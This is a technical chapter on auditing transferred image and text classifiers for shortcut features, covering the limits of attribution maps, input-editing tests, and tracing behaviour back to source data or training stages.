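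Some of these highlights may be correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so the watermark affected their predictions. A network may also need an irrelevant feature to correct a relevant one. Suppose x₁ = a + m, where a describes the animal and m is the brightness that the watermark adds, and x₂ = m. The network can recover a as x₁ − x₂. A correct map then gives x₂ an attribution of −m, although the watermark provides no information about the species. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. Clark and colleagues used absolute values, so their measure does not distinguish this correction from evidence for a class.

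Even so, an engineer usually looks at a map to learn whether the network treats the watermark as evidence for "dog", and these maps hardly depended on whether it did. Shortcuts that researchers found with maps are more convincing when other evidence supports them. For the text on chest X-rays and the logos on trucks, Kauffmann and colleagues also showed that accuracy fell when the artifact no longer helped.

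### Triggers that the target images lack

None of these experiments planted the signal in a source task and then adapted the network to another, but they suggest a serious problem for transfer. Salman and colleagues' adapted networks remained sensitive to yellow squares and tennis balls that appeared nowhere in the target data. Attribution maps of the target images cannot highlight a feature that is absent from all of them.

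In the linear classifier discussed earlier, the second feature was 0 in every target input, and after one step of fine-tuning the weights were 1.91 and 3. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the target input (1, 0) attributions of 1.91 and 0. The 0 is correct because the second feature contributes nothing to that score. Attribution maps for the whole target dataset would therefore all show 0 for the second feature. Its weight of 3 would show up only for an input in which that feature is nonzero, such as (1, 1), where the attributions are 1.91 and 3.

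A different baseline could also reveal the inherited feature. With a baseline of (0, 1), the second feature of the input (1, 0) gets an attribution of −3, because the baseline contains that feature and the input doesn't. But to choose this baseline, the engineer would already have to suspect the second feature.

The argument covers only features that are missing from the target images, unlike gender in faces or stains in tissue.

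### Attribution to training images

A feature missing from the test image may still be visible in the training images from which the network learned it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training images of sheep. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, which does not reveal the cause.

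Their method first looks for the training images that most influenced the prediction. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the network's weights. The influence score of a training image is the cosine similarity

S(train, test) = g(train)·g(test) / (‖g(train)‖ ‖g(test)‖)

A high score S means that a training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels, which produces a map of the training image instead of the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares.

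Bacha and George tested whether such maps identify pixels that matter, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. In each training image, they kept only the 20% of pixels ranked highest by the map, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically clear.

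The red square was in the fine-tuning data, which an engineer normally has, but a yellow square inherited from the source task would be in the source data. It seems possible in principle to apply the method to that data by comparing gradients only for the backbone's weights, but Bacha and George didn't test this. Computing the source loss would require the source images, their labels and the old head, and someone who downloads a backbone often has none of these.

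The errors also have different causes. The sheep without a square was misclassified because the square was missing, so there was a mistake to investigate. An inherited response to yellow squares causes no mistake until a square appears in an image, and an engineer who has only the target data has no failed prediction to start from.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Even when a feature is present in the image, its attribution may not show how the model responds to it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method with two properties, which integrated gradients and SHAP both have:

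- **Completeness:** as described earlier, the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output over several baselines).
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone.

For a model of that kind, the two properties leave no choice. If feature j enters only through the function fⱼ, its attribution must be

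fⱼ(input) − fⱼ(baseline)

This depends on the function at only two points, however the function behaves between them or just beyond the input.

Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and f(t) = t. A second function, g, rises from 0 at slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at t = 0.75, then falls at slope 2 to 1 at t = 1. Both functions start at 0 and end at 1, so both receive an attribution of 1. Near the input, however, increasing t raises f and lowers g. The table adds two more functions that start at 0.

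| Function | Attribution at t = 1 | Effect of slightly increasing t |
|---|---|---|
| f: slope 1 throughout | 1 | Output rises |
| g: slope 2 up to 0.75, then slope −2 | 1 | Output falls |
| Slope 2 up to 0.5, then flat | 1 | No change |
| Slope −1 up to 0.5, then slope 1 | 0 | Output rises |

If t is the brightness of a hospital tag, the last row is the most worrying, because an engineer could wrongly conclude from the attribution of 0 that the model ignores the tag.

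The general theorem treats the engineer's task as a choice between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The engineer sees only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first hypothesis and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method,

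specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do show how the output responds to changes in the feature.

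Fixing the model's behaviour near the input leaves the function unconstrained outside that range, so the proof can raise or lower its value at the baseline until the attribution takes any desired value. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have exactly the same attribution. If the engineer sees that attribution and answers "falling" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for the falling model and 1 − q for the rising one, and these probabilities add up to 1.

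### Whether the worst case is typical

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the theorem follows from very general assumptions. This is a fair objection, because the theorem requires a method to succeed on every model in a large class, and training may never produce the models on which it fails.

Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this with a calculation for a much simpler class of functions, axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. If n = 2 and the baselines have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. But the reported range doesn't hold for every baseline. With a single baseline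 at 0.8, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image tests changed single pixels, while people who read maps look at regions, so this result doesn't directly contradict the success with hospital tags.

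Gradients are a partial answer because they measure local behaviour directly. At t = 1, the gradient of f is 1 and that of g is −2, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the model is sensitive to a feature. But adding a yellow square greatly changes the pixels it covers, so a gradient computed on an image without the square may reveal little about its effect.

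Another response is to drop either completeness or linearity. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any method with both properties and a few further conditions gives the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small when the model is nearly linear. They suspect that such methods may therefore share the gradient's tendency to act as an edge detector, which would fit the watermark results. They keep linearity and drop completeness. In one version of their framework, a feature's attribution is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. This doesn't help with the example above, because f and g both equal 1 at the input and so still get the same attribution.

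*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for language models that has neither property. The method learns scores that rank a model's parts. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this method, but that doesn't guarantee that its scores predict behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a network's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the input.

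### Rankings of correlated features

Another theorem concerns the order in which a map ranks features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it ranks one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random seed.
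- **Complete:** it decides every pair, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that add up to the output.

Suppose dogs and lawns appear together so often that two equally accurate models are possible, one relying more on the dog and the other more on the lawn. A complete ranking of the features must put either the dog or the lawn first. If it is stable and puts the dog first, it does so for both models, so it misrepresents the one that relies more on the lawn. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had feature rankings that were unstable across such models.

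This theorem limits what an engineer can conclude about the task from one model's map, but it doesn't imply that either model's map is wrong. If the lawn ranks first, that may be an accident of one training run rather than evidence that lawns are relevant.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. But the average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, and an engineer auditing a particular model needs to know what that model uses. Transfer adds a complication they don't discuss, because the engineer can retrain the head many times but usually not the backbone. In the earlier example of a backbone with a single internal feature, every head gave x₁ six times as much attribution as x₂. Averaging over those heads would produce a perfectly stable ranking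 that reflects only the source task.

### Errors from removing features

When SHAP and LIME remove part of an image, they have to replace it with something, often a black patch. The altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to the patches themselves. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a vision transformer fine-tuned to detect brain tumours. The model recognised a tumour in a complete scan but predicted "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were covered, although the tumour was still visible.

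This systematic shift is called missingness bias. Its size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's class predictions on masked and complete images,

Σ p(c) log [p(c)/q(c)]

where p(c) is the share of masked images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of complete ones. If the model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

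Such a bias can hide a shortcut. Suppose that covering any patch lowers the tumour score by 2 because the covering is black, and that the hospital tag contributes another 0.5. The tag then gets an importance of 2.5 and every irrelevant patch gets 2, so the tag barely stands out. A transferred backbone might be especially prone to this bias if it has inherited a sensitivity to dark rectangles, though Sridhar and colleagues didn't investigate where the bias comes from.

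One proposed remedy is to correct the model's outputs without retraining it. The correction changes a masked image's class scores, z, to Wz + b, with W and b fitted so that the prediction for the masked image matches the one for the complete image. With two classes, this requires only six numbers. The correction reduced the bias caused by masking on medical images, text and tables. On brain scans, it also led LIME and SHAP to give their highest ranks to patches that better preserved the original prediction when shown alone.

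The explanation then describes the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one in use. The correction is also trained to restore the original prediction even when the mask covers the feature that produced it. It has too few parameters to do this separately for each image, but an engineer looking for a shortcut should compare the maps with and without the correction.

### Confirming a suspicion

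Maps are most useful for checking a visible signal that someone has already named. Based on their experiments, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for an image that contains the suspected signal and for the class associated with that signal. *ViG-Bias* (2024) supports this with hair-colour classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps overlapped significantly more with the face than with the hair in cases affected by the spurious correlation. The researchers could measure this overlap because they had told a segmentation model which regions to outline. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also starts from known sensitive attributes to locate shortcuts.

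In the watermark experiments, a visible mark received attribution even in networks that didn't use it as a clue. The engineer therefore also needs the map of a comparable network that never learned the signal. If the feature is suspected to come from ImageNet, this could be a network trained from scratch on the target data.

The list of source classes is a good place to look for features a network may have inherited. An engineer adapting a network to CIFAR-10 would think of tennis balls from this list, then paste a yellow disc onto some target images and compute the attribution maps. But the advice is to explain the class associated with the signal, and nothing in the target data links a yellow disc to any class. To find the right class, the engineer has to check which predictions change when the disc is added, and that already shows whether the network is sensitive to it.

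## Testing relevance by changing inputs and training data

Salman and colleagues intervened on photographs by pasting on a tennis-ball overlay, a yellow disc, and comparing the predictions with and without it. This changes only one feature of the input, so a change in the prediction shows that the model responds to that feature. Comparing photographs with and without lawns is weaker evidence, because lawns tend to appear with daylight, dogs and open space, which could also affect the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models that respond to a feature in opposite ways can have the same attributions, which is another reason to query the model directly.

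Steering changes a model's internal features. Engineers can also change the input to find out whether the finished model uses a feature, or change the training data to find out where that use came from.

### Adding, removing and swapping a feature

If x is an input with the feature and x′ is the same input without it, the effect of the feature on that input is

f(x) − f(x′)

Adding a feature is the only way to test whether the model is sensitive to it when the target inputs lack it. Removing a feature shows whether existing predictions depend on it. Swapping one feature for another often keeps the input more natural. For example, an engineer could replace the left digit in one of Bob's joined pairs with another digit.

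Removing a feature can fail to reveal its influence when another feature can substitute for it. Suppose a scene classifier's outdoor score is max(lawn, sky), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In a photograph with both, removing either one alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Adding either one to an indoor photograph raises the score from 0 to 1. If removing a feature has no effect, the model doesn't need it for that input but may still use it for others.

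### From a proposed cue to a verified one

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate such tests for text classifiers. Their main task uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on this task.

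GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might serve as cues. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. A second language model checks the code. The procedure then discards duplicates and keeps cues associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

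An association in the data doesn't show that a model uses the cue, so the next step screens the model's errors. If a classifier treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it should predict contradiction too often for pairs that contain "not" but have a different correct label. Suppose it does so for 6% of 1,000 such texts, compared with 2% of 1,000 texts without the cue. The overall rate is 80 in 2,000, or 4%, and the test statistic is

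z = (0.06 − 0.02) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 4.6

The cue passes if the one-sided p-value is below 0.01, which requires a z above about 2.3. But the two groups contain different texts, and those with "not" may also be longer or harder.

To remove this doubt, GPT-4o edits each text so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and the second model labels the edited text without knowing the intended answer. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again. For every accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava calculate

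Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where the label is the one associated with the cue. They count the cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

The test has to be paired because an edited text and its original are not independent. Suppose four texts have probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 before editing, and 0.82, 0.51, 0.33 and 0.12 afterwards. Every probability falls by 0.07 to 0.09. A paired test compares the average fall of 0.08 with the small variation between the falls, which gives t = −19.6. An unpaired test compares the same 0.08 with the large differences between texts, which gives t = −0.4, so it would miss a consistent effect.

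### What the edits revealed

The table shows four of the ten MNLI cues. The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue is associated with its label in the data, where 1 means no association.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average Δp in BERT | Verified in BERT | Verified in RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implication | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
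| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 points | No | No |

All ten cues had passed the screening test in both models, but the edits verified nine in BERT and six in RoBERTa. Both models had the same target data and the same edited texts, so the target data alone do not determine which cues a transferred model uses. The difference could come from pretraining, architecture or fine-tuning settings.

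Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the cue in the last row as evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee use. This example is less convincing, because removing the cue lowered BERT's probability about as much as removing negation did. The test had only 27 pairs of texts and, by their calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so it doesn't establish whether BERT uses the cue.

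On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the edits verified all ten cues in both models. Removing mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. But the edits usually removed several cues at once, so these figures are upper limits on what each cue contributes. For example, removing interjections along with other cues lowered the probability by 24 points, but removing them alone had no statistically significant effect in BERT.

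The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The test shows that BERT uses both insults and mentions of religion. It can't show that an insult is a relevant sign of a toxic comment while a mention of a religion usually isn't. Judging relevance requires knowing what the label is supposed to mean.

In film reviews, words of praise and criticism had odds ratios of about 5 on average, yet none of the 13 cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could test had a significant effect. An edit that keeps a review favourable has to replace "excellent" with other praise. The result therefore shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular word, and it may still use praise in general.

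The edits are fairly reliable. Of 100 accepted edits, a human reviewer found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the cue. Even a good edit changes other things, such as length and phrasing, which can shift predictions on their own, just as masking part of an image can. An engineer can estimate this effect by making an equally large edit that leaves the suspected feature in place.

A person or model also has to propose the feature before it can be tested. Using GPT-4o to propose cues makes this easier, but the method finds only cues that a line of code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes differences in topic and style, which a transferred language model could easily have learned.

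### Removing classes from the source data

Editing inputs can show that a model reacts to a yellow disc, but not whether the tennis-ball class in ImageNet caused the reaction. To test that, researchers would have to remove the class from the source data, pretrain again, adapt the new network and repeat the input edits. Jain, Salman and colleagues did this kind of retraining for all of ImageNet's classes in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022).

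Removing classes one at a time would reveal little, because ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds and the others can stand in for any one of them. They therefore trained 7,540 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the 1,000 classes, and adapted them to target tasks. The influence of a source class C on a target image t is

influence = average p(correct label) with C − average p(correct label) without C

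where the averages are over the networks whose source data did or did not include C. If the correct label gets an average probability of 0.62 with the class and 0.66 without it, the influence is −0.04, and the class hurts.

For CIFAR-10, the most helpful source classes included a kind of frog and a kind of horse, which match two of its classes. "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the most harmful. Jain and colleagues then removed the most harmful classes and pretrained again. The table shows the accuracy of a new head on a frozen backbone for four of their 11 target tasks. It also shows the results of a simpler approach that keeps only source classes related to the target classes.

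| Target task | All of ImageNet | Most harmful classes removed | Only related classes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| Pets | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Cars | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Food | 56.2% | 56.9% | 39.4% |

Removing harmful ImageNet classes improved accuracy on 10 of the 11 tasks, though often by less than a percentage point. Each result is the best from trying different numbers of removed classes, which makes small gains look more reliable than they are. Keeping only related classes usually gave much lower accuracy than using all of ImageNet, so classes that seem unrelated must supply useful features.

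The method can also help explain individual errors. The adapted network often mistook one CIFAR-10 dog for a horse, and the source class "sorrel horse" had a strong negative influence on its predictions for that image. Removing the class from the source data made the network recognise the dog more often. But across 26 of the strongest cases of negative influence, removing the class improved the prediction in 16 and made it worse in nine. An influence is an average over networks trained on random halves of ImageNet, so it doesn't guarantee what will happen when only one of the 1,000 classes is removed.

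Removing a class also doesn't identify the feature responsible. Photographs of sorrel horses contain brown coats, long legs and probably meadows, and retraining without the photographs removes all of these together. Finding out which feature misled the network would require editing the picture of the dog.

The 7,540 pretraining runs would take roughly 157 days on one graphics processor, at about half an hour per network. Estimating the influence of single source images, such as a flying lawnmower that made a similarly shaped aeroplane harder to recognise, required training 71,828 networks. Because this takes so much computation, *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) looked for more efficient ways to choose which source classes to drop.

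### Rewriting part of a language model's training

Pretraining a large language model thousands of times is not feasible. Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between two existing models partly because pretraining one model on several different collections of text would have cost too much.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed to test changes to pretraining data. They took saved checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public, edited the text that came next in training, and repeated only that part of the training. In one experiment, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned professions the model had stereotyped by gender. This reduced the stereotype in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for both male- and female-stereotyped professions.

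They also studied facts that a model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms in a fact, such as Paris and France, lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. To suppress the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either term, which was 17% to 44% of the text. Documents that seem obviously responsible for a behaviour may account for only part of it.

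Repeating the training on unchanged text produced slightly different models, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors. They therefore ran each condition three to five times. Each experiment covers at most 500 steps of early training and tests the pretrained model itself. To learn about transfer, researchers would also have to fine-tune both versions and check whether the difference persists.

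Other methods estimate the influence of pretraining examples without retraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how far each example moves a model towards its final weights. This is useful for studying pretraining, but it doesn't show which examples affected a particular target task.

### Crediting behaviour to a stage of training

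Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the effect of a whole stage of training with a method first released in June 2025. They define this effect as

performance of the final model − performance of the final model had the stage not happened

Computing the second term would normally require retraining. The method instead estimates how much of the weight change from each step of the stage remains after the later steps.

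With a single weight and plain gradient descent, a small displacement shrinks or grows at each later step by a factor of

1 − ηH

where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss. Suppose a step moves the weight by 0.5, and ten more steps follow with η = 0.1 and H = 2. The factor is 0.8, so 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.054 of the displacement remains. If performance rises by 3 for each unit of the weight, the step's estimated effect is about 0.16. The method does this for all the weights, includes momentum and weight decay, and adds up the effects of the steps in a stage.

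To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages, then retrained them, leaving out a different stage each time. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, or toxic comments in CivilComments. The table gives the correlation, across test examples, between the estimated effects and the effects measured by retraining. DVEmb is an earlier method that traces influence to individual training examples.

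| Dataset | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Stage attribution | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CivilComments | Stage attribution | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The estimates are good for CivilComments but only moderate for the first stage on CelebA. A high correlation shows that the method identifies which examples a stage affected most, though its estimates of the size of those effects could still be wrong.

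They also used the scores to look for the origin of spurious correlations. They divided an ordinary CelebA training run into ten stages and estimated how much each one helped the blond-hair model predict gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the correct gender by 0.113, while skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. On CivilComments, skipping the three highest-scoring stages made the model worse at predicting mentions of identity, and skipping the two with negative scores made it better. Since the other eight stages all had positive scores, skipping almost any of them might have lowered the likelihood somewhat. Skipping randomly chosen stages would show how much it mattered to choose the highest-scoring ones.

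These experiments don't show how much of a behaviour comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning, which is the main question for transfer, because the networks were already pretrained and every stage studied was part of the later training. Pretraining would also be the hardest stage to assess, because the bound on the method's error grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow a stage. The method also needs gradients and optimiser states recorded during training, which someone who downloads a backbone rarely has.

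### Checking a transferred classifier

An engineer with only the backbone and the target data can still run most of the useful tests. It makes sense to start with the ones that don't require suspecting a specific problem first.

1. **Compare with training from scratch.** The engineer trains the same architecture from random weights on the same target data. If the pretrained network is more accurate, this rules out negative transfer on that test set. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached 77.7% on a shape-matching task, while training from scratch stayed at 0%. Such a gap shows that pretraining helped but not which features were responsible. The network trained from scratch is also a control for the later steps.

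2. **Split the results by data source.** Separate scores for each hospital, collection or group of people can rule out the possibility that a good average hides a failure in one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT classifier scored 92.6% on CivilComments overall, but only 59.0% on the worst combination of toxicity label and identity group. Similar scores everywhere don't rule out a shortcut that works equally well in every source, or a reaction to something that none of them contains.

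3. **Use attribution maps to form hypotheses.** The most informative maps are likely to be those of errors from the weakest source, next to maps of the same inputs from the network trained from scratch. The list of source classes may suggest features that the target images lack. This step rules out nothing by itself, because a model may use a feature that its maps don't reveal.

4. **Intervene on each suspected feature.** The engineer adds, removes or swaps the feature in many inputs, compares each prediction with the original, and makes control edits of the same size. An effect clearly larger than that of the control edits rules out the possibility that the model ignores the feature. If there is no visible effect and the confidence interval is narrow, this rules out a large average effect of that edit on inputs of that kind.

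Making the same edits for the network trained from scratch helps locate the cause. If it reacts just as strongly, the target data are enough to produce the reaction, and the engineer should look there first. If only the pretrained network reacts, the sensitivity probably came from the pretrained backbone. Someone with access to the source data could then pretrain without the suspected class and repeat the edits. If the reaction remains, that class was not necessary for it. Someone who knows the target task should judge whether the reaction is a fault. For example, a radiologist can say whether a mark on an X-ray indicates the disease or only the hospital where the image was taken.
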